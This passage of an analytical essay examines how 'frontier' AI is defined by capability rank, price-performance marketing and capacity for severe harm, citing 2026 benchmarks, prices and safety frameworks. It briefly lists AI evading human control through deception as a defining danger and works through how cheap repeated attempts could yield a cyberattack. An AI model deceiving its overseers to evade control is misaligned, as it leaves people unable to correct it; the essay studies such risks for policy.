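| 50% | 45% | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 85.5% | 5.6 points | 14.6 points |

At 14 points a year, the smallest gap in the table is about two weeks of progress and the largest is just over a year.

The last row also matters for long jobs. The flagship is right 95% of the time, so it fails on 5% of tasks. The cheaper model is right 85.5% of the time and fails on 14.5%, almost three times as many. If a job has ten steps, an error at any step ruins it, and errors are independent, the flagship would finish 60% of such jobs and the cheaper model 21%.

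Easy tests can almost completely hide a gap in capability. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 165 should score 98.4% and one with an ECI of 174 should score 99.8%. A buyer who saw only those scores would reasonably choose the cheaper model, despite the 9-point difference in ECI.

The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates this loss of precision. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, gives an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives it only to within 4 points.

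*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark suits models from a particular period, and that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap between open and closed models over time. Replacement benchmarks are getting harder to find. A November report from the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

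### What harder tests show

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark on November 1, 2026. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialized suppliers and cover 11 fields in which the firm expects advanced models to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. Opus 5.5 had the best score on the first day, at only 12%.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. Opus 5.5, which had been near the top of the ECI a month earlier, scored 12%, less than two-thirds of Astra's score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took all of the top six places, so on this test at least, open-weight models had not caught up a week before Dborin's date. The paper mentions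 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mainly because, among the very cheapest models, no other gave better results for the money.

GDPx scores depend on a model's safety filters as well as its ability. Some models have safety classifiers, which automatically block requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a blocked task earns no credit. Kan and colleagues think this lowered the overall scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, probably led in biology because its rivals refused more often. A cheaper model with weaker filters could therefore outscore a more capable one.

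A smaller model came first on another difficult test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Models act as tax professionals and must go through a client's records and spot problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria.

| Model | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |
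| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 is a cheaper model from the same family as Opus 5.5. Its lead is too small to show that it is generally better at tax work, but the results suggest that a smaller model can perform about as well as the flagship in its family on some hard professional tasks. The low-cost DeepSeek model, by contrast, passed one-ninth as many attempts as Sonnet.

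A model can also lead the field without being good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

### What extra inference compute can buy

All these comparisons treat a model as having one level of ability, but results depend on how much computation it can use when it answers. The ECI rates the model and not the effort setting, so Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.5 at low and at extra-high effort with the same score of 158.6. A customer who chooses low effort to save money may get worse results than that score suggests.

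Effort also makes it harder to tell which model is cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost 40% as much per token. On the firm's coding index, Astra at maximum effort scored 2 points higher than Sol and cost about the same per task, because it used only a third as many tokens. On the firm's general index, the two models tied at 61 points, but Sol cost less per task because Astra's savings in tokens did not make up for its higher price.

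A customer can also run a cheap model several times on the same problem. Suppose the model solves a type of problem 30% of the time and costs one-sixth as much per attempt as a flagship that solves 60%. Six attempts then cost the same as one flagship attempt, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently and that someone can tell which answer is right. A programmer can often check by running tests, but someone who wants legal advice usually can't check, and so may be no better off with six answers than with one.

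A cheaper model can also match the best ones on a single task if it is trained for that task. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier at Airbnb that checks content for violations of the company's policy on transparent pricing and payments. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion effective parameters, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. In a test on 10,000 examples, it matched the quality of frontier models at about 1% of the cost and answered in under a tenth of a second. This result doesn't show whether the model can write software or do mathematics, so it has no bearing on whether it is a frontier model.

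Another option is to send only the hard cases to a larger model. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (December 4, 2026), Nambiar tested cheaper setups on a banking benchmark at three budget levels. He adapted the instructions to each model, because the same prompt can make different models fail in different ways. In one setup, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on tasks held back for the final test and counted the inference cost of the whole process.

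Nambiar's costs don't include the developers' time, which can be substantial. If the frontier model cost $1 per case, the cheaper setup would save 93 cents, and a company that spent $50,000 building it would need about 54,000 cases to break even. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

Routing saves this much only if hard cases are rare. Suppose a small model costs 2.5% as much as the large one and tries every case first. To keep the total cost at 7% of what the large model would cost alone, the small model can send it at most 4.5% of cases. If a quarter of cases needed the large model, the total would rise to 27.5%.

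### Whether the label belongs to a model or a system

Several of these results belong to a combination of a model and other things: instructions, tools, repeated attempts or a second model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such combinations are becoming a more important source of progress. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. They call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains" and distinguish three main kinds:

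| Kind | Source of the improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation while the model answers | Longer reasoning or many parallel attempts |
| Systems gain | Additions built around or onto the model | Tools, several cooperating agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow use |
| Asset gain | Restricted resources that the developer lacks | Classified data or specialized hardware |

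The paper argues that most rules and company policies are based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do, so the developer can test for dangerous abilities before release. If users can add abilities later, those tests will miss some of them. Improvements made outside the model are also far cheaper than training a large model, and anyone can copy a good method once it is published. The paper therefore recommends adding rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services while keeping the existing rules for models.

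Some of the evidence is directly about cheap models. One technique for combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although its ECI is about 7 points lower. Goemans and colleagues conclude that inference compute can shrink the gap between "frontier" and "sub-frontier" models.

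They add that this works only within limits. Both examples also compare a weaker model that got extra help with a stronger model that didn't. The owner of the stronger model can use the same techniques, and the paper notes that complex systems can benefit more when the underlying model is better. If so, equal help would leave the gap in place or even widen it. Goemans and colleagues also accept that the base model still matters and that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully advance what AI can do.

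This suggests comparing models with the same tools and the same budget for each task when deciding which ones to call "frontier". A small model that matches last year's best under those conditions can be called a frontier model by the Forum's test. If it succeeds only with extra attempts and elaborate software, calling the whole setup a frontier system is more accurate. That usage fits the Seoul commitments, which cover systems as well as models.

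Results from systems that route between a small and a larger model need more careful interpretation, because the larger model may be responsible for the strong results. One check is to remove the larger model and rerun the test. If performance on the hard cases drops sharply, the small model was not at the frontier, even if the combination was cheap.

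## The price-performance frontier and how marketing uses the word

Developers also use "frontier" in a sense that includes price. The price-performance frontier is the set of models that no rival beats on both price and performance. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier, and a shopper could also draw one for laptops by plotting weight against battery life.

### Four invented models

Give each model a score s and a price p. Model j pushes model i off the price-performance frontier if

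s(j) ≥ s(i) and p(j) ≤ p(i)

unless the two models tie on both. Take four models, each with the price of running the same set of tasks:

| Model | Score | Price | Rival that is better and cheaper | On the price-performance frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | $30 | None | Yes |
| Q | 84 | $5 | None | Yes |
| R | 80 | $8 | Q | No |
| S | 60 | $0.50 | None | Yes |

Q scores higher than R and costs less, so a buyer who cares only about score and price has no reason to choose R. P has the highest score and S has the lowest price, so both are on the frontier. S is on it even though it scores 30 points below P and 20 points below R.

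The cheapest model is always on this frontier, however bad it is. Even a free program that answered at random would qualify. A model can also join the frontier without improving. If the developer cut R's price to $4, R would join, but its status under the Forum's, the British and the European definitions would not change.

In September, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up in R's position. It cost $2/$12 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, at $2/$10. Willison (2026) concluded in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* that nobody had a reason to use Terra anymore.

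### From cheap models to "frontier intelligence"

In March 2026, developers still marketed their small models as such. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano were for tasks that did not need the full model. Anthropic described Claude Haiku 4.5 as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, and Google described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as its smallest and most cost-effective.

By July, the vocabulary had changed. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) uses "frontier" in three ways. The title refers to the price-performance frontier, the only one of the three senses that includes Luna, the cheapest model in the family. OpenAI also compares Luna with models that were "frontier-class a year ago", meaning the leading models of 2025, and refers to the "frontier end" of its range, which is Sol, then its most capable model.

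The September announcement mixes the meanings more closely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the two models as "advancing the frontier on cost efficiency", a claim about price and performance together. In the line under the title, however, OpenAI promises "frontier intelligence", which sounds like a claim about capability alone. OpenAI also acknowledges that the most demanding projects still call for Astra. A charitable reading is that "frontier intelligence" refers to Astra's capability, and that Sol and Luna have some of it because OpenAI trained them with similar methods. But smaller models usually share methods with their company's flagship, so by this reading almost any of them could be said to offer frontier intelligence.

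The same shift in meaning can easily happen with model S. "S is on the price-performance frontier", which is true, naturally shortens to "S is at the frontier" and then easily becomes "S is a frontier model". A customer who knows the term from policy will take S for one of the most capable models in the world, and may assume that the developer's safety commitments for frontier models cover it.

Developers also weigh performance against things other than price. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the term "performance-efficiency frontier" for long cybersecurity tasks and measured efficiency in output tokens. Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while using about a third as many tokens. Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the cost, because a developer that charged three times as much per token would cancel the saving.

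### What developers claimed in 2026

AI companies were competing on price by the summer. In July, Google released several cheaper Flash models. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, three weeks after launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), such cuts often come months after a launch, and cheap Chinese open-weight models had added to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

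In September, xAI pitched Grok 4.7 on price-performance. At $2 for input and $6 for output, it cost less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol matched Grok's input price a day later, and Mills observed that new releases had eliminated much of Grok's advantage within 24 hours.

The table lists the main claims. The claims about Google's model come from Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*, and those about DeepSeek's model come from Mills. The Microsoft claim comes from *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, an essay by Suleyman (2026), who heads the company's AI division. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

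| Model | Claim | Compared with | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Better results with up to 17% fewer output tokens | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Coding, reasoning and multimodal tasks |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, inside Microsoft's MDASH system | 12 percentage points higher at half the cost | Anthropic's Mythos | CyberGym (cybersecurity) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Better results at nearly 99% lower cost per task | Claude Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam (professional work) |
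| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Better results at a lower price | DeepSeek's previous flagship | "A number of benchmarks" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Equal performance | Claude Fable 5.1 | "Most work" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% lower running cost | Claude Opus 5 | Typical workloads |
| GPT-6 Sol | Better results at 9% of the cost per task | Claude Opus 5 | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Nearly equal performance at one-fifth of the token price | GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and professional work |

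The relative definitions require comparing a model with all the leading models of its day across a range of tests, and no row does this. Even if all the claims are accurate, none shows that a model is at the frontier by those definitions.

Microsoft achieved its result with a system of models, and Suleyman says openly that the new performance curve belongs to "a system rather than a model". Microsoft designed the small model to handle up to 90% of tasks, and MDASH passes the hardest ones to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. If the split on CyberGym was exactly 90 to 10, the system would have lost at most 10 points by failing every task sent to GPT-5.4, and it would still have beaten Mythos by 2. However, 90% is the upper limit of the design, and if GPT-5.4 handled a fifth of the tasks, it could account for the whole lead.

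### How an accurate claim can mislead

The models used for comparison are often out of date. OpenAI's main comparisons for GPT-6 Sol used Opus 5, but Willison noted that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about an hour before Sol came out. In July, OpenAI called Luna's performance "comparable" to that of the leading models of a year earlier. Comparable performance doesn't quite meet the Forum's test, because a frontier model has to outperform those models.

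Developers also compare new models with their own older ones. If DeepSeek's previous flagship was V4 Pro, beating it proves little, since V4 Pro scored below Google's best model of November 2025 on Epoch AI's index. Google compared Gemini 3.6 Flash with the previous Flash while its stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was reportedly months late. A new model can still be strong when its comparator is weak. Gemini 3.5 Flash was already slightly above the Forum's line in Epoch AI's August scores, so a better successor probably is too.

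Anthropic said in one sentence that Opus 5.5 performs level with Fable 5.1 and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. A hurried reader could conclude that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1's performance for 40% less than Fable 5.1 costs. Its list price is actually 60% lower than Fable 5.1's, so this misreading makes Opus 5.5 look like worse value than it is.

A single favorable benchmark can also become a general claim. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* lists several comparisons between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5:

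| Test | GPT-6 Sol's effort setting | Opus 5's effort setting | Sol's cost per task, relative to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Extra-high | Maximum | 9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Extra-high | Medium | About 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Maximum | Whichever scored highest | 40% |

Gangwar (2026) writes in the summary of *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that Sol "reportedly outperforms Claude Opus 5 at just 9% of its cost". The summary omits the benchmark and the effort settings, and presents the most favorable of the three figures as a general comparison of the two models.

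List prices help explain the differences in cost. Sol's input and output tokens each cost 40% as much as Opus 5's, which could account for the whole saving on Agents' Last Exam. For Sol to cost 9% as much as Opus 5 on AutomationBench, it would also have to use less than a quarter as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. That is plausible, because Opus 5 was running at maximum effort on that benchmark.

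On OSWorld, Sol at extra-high effort scored 60.5% and Opus 5 at medium effort scored 60.3%. This is a fair price-performance comparison for finding the cheapest way to score about 60%, but it doesn't show which model is more capable, because Opus 5 might have done better at a higher setting. OpenAI's comparison on the coding benchmark DeepSWE is more useful for judging capability because it used each model's best score. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 69.9% and Sol scored 68.8%, although Sol cost about 80% less per task.

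Outside testing can also produce different results. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), the only independent measurement available at launch found that the new models were no more capable than the ones they replaced, and that Luna was less capable. A single early measurement is weak evidence, but the developer didn't choose it.

### Price per token and cost per task

Advertised prices are usually per token, but customers want to finish tasks. Suppose that one model charges $2 per million output tokens and uses 60,000 tokens for a task, while another charges $10 and uses 10,000. Ignoring input, the costs are:

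$2 × 60,000 / 1,000,000 = $0.12

$10 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = $0.10

The model with the higher price per token is cheaper to use. The lower-priced model saves money only if it needs less than five times as many tokens.

How price is measured also determines which model is on the price-performance frontier. If these two models have the same score, the frontier excludes the second when the chart uses price per token and the first when it uses cost per task.

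Failures widen the cost gap. If the first model succeeds 60% of the time and the second 90%, and the customer retries each task until it succeeds, the average cost per completed task is $0.12 / 0.6 = $0.20 for the first and $0.10 / 0.9 = $0.11 for the second. These figures exclude the cost of detecting failures.

For agents, which work through a job in many steps, the price of cached input can matter more than either headline price. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that an agent rereads its whole context at every step, mostly from the cache, and that Anthropic says these reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. Here is an invented job that reads 20 million tokens from the cache, writes 400,000 to it and produces 100,000 tokens of output, at the prices in Vonk's table:

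| | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $4.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Cache writes | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Output | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Total | $8.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Fable 5.1's list prices for input and output are twice those of Opus 5, but the job costs the same on both because Fable's cache reads are half the price. Opus 5.5 does the job for 47% less than either, even if it uses as many tokens. Based on list prices alone, it would be 20% cheaper than Opus 5 and 60% cheaper than Fable.

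Anthropic's 40% figure is for cost per task, which is more informative than a list price, but it applies to default settings. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the saving held at default effort but that the model cost more at maximum effort. Someone who picks Opus 5.5 for its best performance may therefore not get the advertised saving.

### Why a low price does not mean a weak model

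A low price doesn't mean that a model is behind the frontier, either. Price also depends on the developer's costs, its profit margin and the competition, and the same model often sells at several prices. Franzen lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.15/$0.60 most of the time and at double that during peak hours. The prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. Meta charges $1.25/$4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3 at its standard rate and $0.10/$0.20 at its "Contributor" rate.

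GPT-5.6 Luna's 80% price cut in July also came without a new model. OpenAI attributed the price cut to greater efficiency. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would reduce costs by about 30%, so the rest of the price cut must have come from other savings, a lower margin or both. OpenAI cut Terra's price by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, although all three models belong to the same family.

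Prices can also rise without any gain in capability. OpenAI charges double for fast mode on GPT-5.6 Sol, as Anthropic did on Opus 5.

The hardware a model needs also matters. Suleyman writes that a Microsoft model trained for Excel performs about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and is small enough to run on older Nvidia chips, such as the A100, instead of the latest and most expensive ones. Over time, the same price also buys a much more capable model. Willison lists only two OpenAI models that cost less than GPT-6 Luna, both from 2025 and "far weaker". One of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, cost the same for input and only $0.10 less per million output tokens.

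### Which models OpenAI counts as "frontier" in its own research

In December, OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar used "frontier" for a category of products. Their paper, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), studies how businesses use the company's "frontier reasoning models" and treats "frontier models" and "large reasoning models" as interchangeable terms. Under this usage, a model is frontier if it is large and can reason at length. Other companies' models don't affect the category, so an OpenAI model would stay in it even if Anthropic or Google had a better one.

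According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests per active business user to frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. OpenAI released three model families during this period, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

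If the frontier category includes mid-priced models such as GPT-6 Sol, some of the growth may reflect lower prices rather than rising demand for the most capable model available. The study also compared 19 types of department and found that those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, tended to increase their use of frontier models faster. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for only about 12% of the variation between departments.

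### Is "frontier AI" itself a promotional term?

Some critics object to the term even for the most capable models. In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich argued for rejecting "frontier AI" because it feeds hype and borrows imagery from colonial expansion. The term's history gives some support to the charge of hype. Four leading developers named their industry body after it, and Suleyman now extends the word to customers, advising companies on how "to build a frontier firm".

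Another criticism is that the word makes the largest models look like the natural choice. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers should decide what a task requires, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin. In the example above, a job that needs a score of 55 would go to S, at one-sixtieth of the price of P. The paper also cites research by Varoquaux and colleagues, who found that many valuable applications don't need large models and warned that the race for scale can distort research priorities and concentrate power.

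Policymakers have a good reason to want a category for the most capable models, but they don't need to call it "frontier". If these models create risks that others don't, a law has to single them out, or it will either miss them or burden every small developer with the same duties. This is the usual defense of the word, but President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used other terms. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is clumsy, but companies are unlikely to use it to market cheap models.

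## Frontier as the capacity to cause severe harm

In their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as very capable general-purpose models that could do the public severe harm. Severe harm means significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. The paper's examples are helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

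The definition uses the word "could" because many of the proposed safety measures apply before anyone knows what a model can do. In 2023, no model on the market appeared capable of causing severe harm, but the paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. Under this definition, how a model ranks against others matters only as a sign of possible danger, since a model that advances the state of the art may have abilities that nobody has yet measured.

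President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained a similar definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the full text. A "dual-use foundation model" had broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order listed three such dangers:

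- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight through deception

The minimum size excluded smaller, cheaper models, such as one with 8 billion parameters, however dangerous they were. A model could still meet the definition if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

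Anthropic's flagship model in early September had two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available directly only to vetted users. Under its rule on safeguards, the executive order would have treated them alike, although Fable is much harder to misuse.

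### Turning danger into a legal definition

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues discuss how a law could make their definition precise. They say the law should cover a model only if there is good reason to consider it dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether the law applies. These aims conflict because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its training plan.

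One task is to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to count. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list, but the list might grow until it burdened harmless projects. Legislators could limit this by telling the regulator what to consider, such as the likely scale and probability of harms that would not happen without the model ("counterfactual" harms). According to the appendix, such estimates would probably be very difficult and contentious.

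Another task is to decide which planned models might have those capabilities. The simplest option is a compute threshold. The appendix also discusses comparing each new model with the most capable model that has been shown to be safe. A model expected to perform worse than the safe one would be exempt, and this cutoff would rise as regulators cleared more models.

That comparison helps to classify a small sibling only when the flagship lacks a dangerous capability. A sibling that is weaker in every relevant way then probably lacks it too, and the EU's code of practice makes a similar allowance for "similarly safe" models. If the flagship has the capability, the sibling may or may not have it. Even the first inference can fail, because a model trained with less compute may have better data or a more efficient algorithm. Anderljung and colleagues found none of the options they considered fully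 satisfying.

### How danger differs from rank

A model that can help cause severe harm remains dangerous after newer models surpass it. Suppose a model must score 70 on a test of hacking skill before it can help an amateur cause severe damage. A company's flagship model scores 75 and its smaller model scores 72, so both are dangerous. A year later, a new flagship scores 90. The older small model is now far behind, but an attacker can do as much with it as before. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this, writing that once regulators have identified some dangerous systems, it will be possible to recognize training runs that are likely to produce similar capabilities, even if they don't reach the state of the art.

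A model can also stop being dangerous without changing. If software companies fixed the flaws that a model with a score of 72 can exploit, severe damage might require a score of 80, and the sibling would no longer qualify. The appendix lists better defenses as one reason a model might leave the category. Unlike a filter on one company's model, such defenses work against every model, including those that people have downloaded and modified. AI can help build them, but only if defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them.

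Counting only counterfactual harm means comparing models again, but with whatever an attacker can already use rather than with the best model in the world. A weak model adds little danger if a stronger one is just as easy to misuse. But if the stronger model has good safeguards, a weaker one that anyone can download and modify may add more.

Price can matter too, although neither definition mentions it. Suppose a flagship produces a working cyberattack in 20% of attempts and a small model in 1%, at one-fortieth of the cost. (That is the ratio between the output prices of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.) For the price of one flagship attempt, an attacker could make 40 attempts with the small model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%, compared with 20% for the flagship. An attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, so failed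 attempts matter little. But if the small model can't do the task at all, more attempts won't help.

### How developers test cheaper models

Large developers apply harm-based tests through safety frameworks, company policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the still-unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

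Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Three weeks later, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 separately, although it was cheaper and similar in ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) puts it at the same level. Anthropic used the earlier results to interpret the new ones, noting that Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

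Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the system card, at 40% of Fable 5.1's price per token. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic temporarily set its filters to block more than usual while it worked on reducing false alarms.

Developers sometimes apply lighter safeguards to their smaller models. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it said its tests had found only limited risk that the model would help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released Haiku under a less strict safety standard than it used for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The lighter safeguards followed from test results, not from the model's size or price, which is how a harm-based test should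 work for a small model.

Those results are weak evidence about its successor, Haiku 5.5. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model scored 1620 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1437 for GPT-6 Luna. It is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that the price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens fell by 90%, from $1/$5 to $0.10/$0.50, which is what OpenAI charges for Luna. These changes don't show that Haiku 5.5 could cause severe harm, but they do show why each generation needs its own tests.

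Likewise, if Astra reaches a dangerous level, OpenAI can't tell from that result alone whether Luna does too. It can either test Luna or give it Astra's safeguards as a precaution, though those safeguards would probably block more harmless requests than necessary.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheap model specialized for cybersecurity. It is hard to classify because Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from "frontier AI", even dangerous ones such as a model that searches for highly toxic compounds. They argue that more targeted laws suit such models better, since their makers intend or at least foresee the harm.

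A footnote in their paper limits this exclusion. A foundation model counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field. Flash Cyber's name suggests that Google built it from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. If so, and if Flash Cyber could cause severe harm, then Gemini 3.5 Flash was a frontier model under this definition even before Google adapted it.

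The Google model's low price is not good evidence that it is harmless. Microsoft's small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with help from a larger model, beat Anthropic's Mythos on a cybersecurity benchmark. But such results don't show that a model is dangerous, since defenders also need to find vulnerabilities in order to fix them. The model is dangerous if it can help an attacker cause severe harm that they couldn't cause without it. Google could reduce the risk by giving access only to trusted defenders, but as with Mythos 5.1, that would not change what the model can do.

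It is most sensible to test a specialized model like Flash Cyber against a safety framework's cybersecurity threshold, whether or not anyone calls it "frontier". Its performance in other fields has little bearing on its cybersecurity risk.

### What Anthropic's November pause covers

The meaning of "frontier" had practical consequences in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive announced several voluntary limits on the company's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

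One limit is a pause on general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the release of "new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, to the standard that "more capable models require". Another limit is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait is experimental and applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

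Amodei proposes similar rules for legislation, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes at length. The wording of each measure affects whether it would cover a small sibling that is weaker than models already on sale:

| Measure | Models covered | Would it cover the small sibling? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause on general release | "new frontier models" | Probably not, given the stated reason |
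| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each model that "advances the frontier" | No, on the natural reading |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | A frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" | No |
| Proposed risk assessments | Each "new frontier model" | Depends on how the law defines the term |

None of these phrases refers to size or price. The release pause is meant to address the risk of misuse, so it could cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking. The 14-day wait depends on relative capability, so a cheaper model could trigger it. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 "advances the frontier", and it rated Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research as equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. If "slightly above" counts as an advance, a new model like Opus 5.5 would have to wait.

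The scope of such rules also affects how much they slow AI development. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the proposed 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, developers could avoid it by improving their models in small steps.

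### The problem of testing first

The main objection to a harm-based definition is that developers learn whether a model is dangerous only by testing it, so they can't use the definition to decide in advance which models they must test. Anderljung and colleagues call this the most notable drawback of their approach. Some contributors to their paper preferred to define frontier development as work that aims to produce new and broad capabilities. A regulator could identify such work without first assessing whether the model is dangerous.

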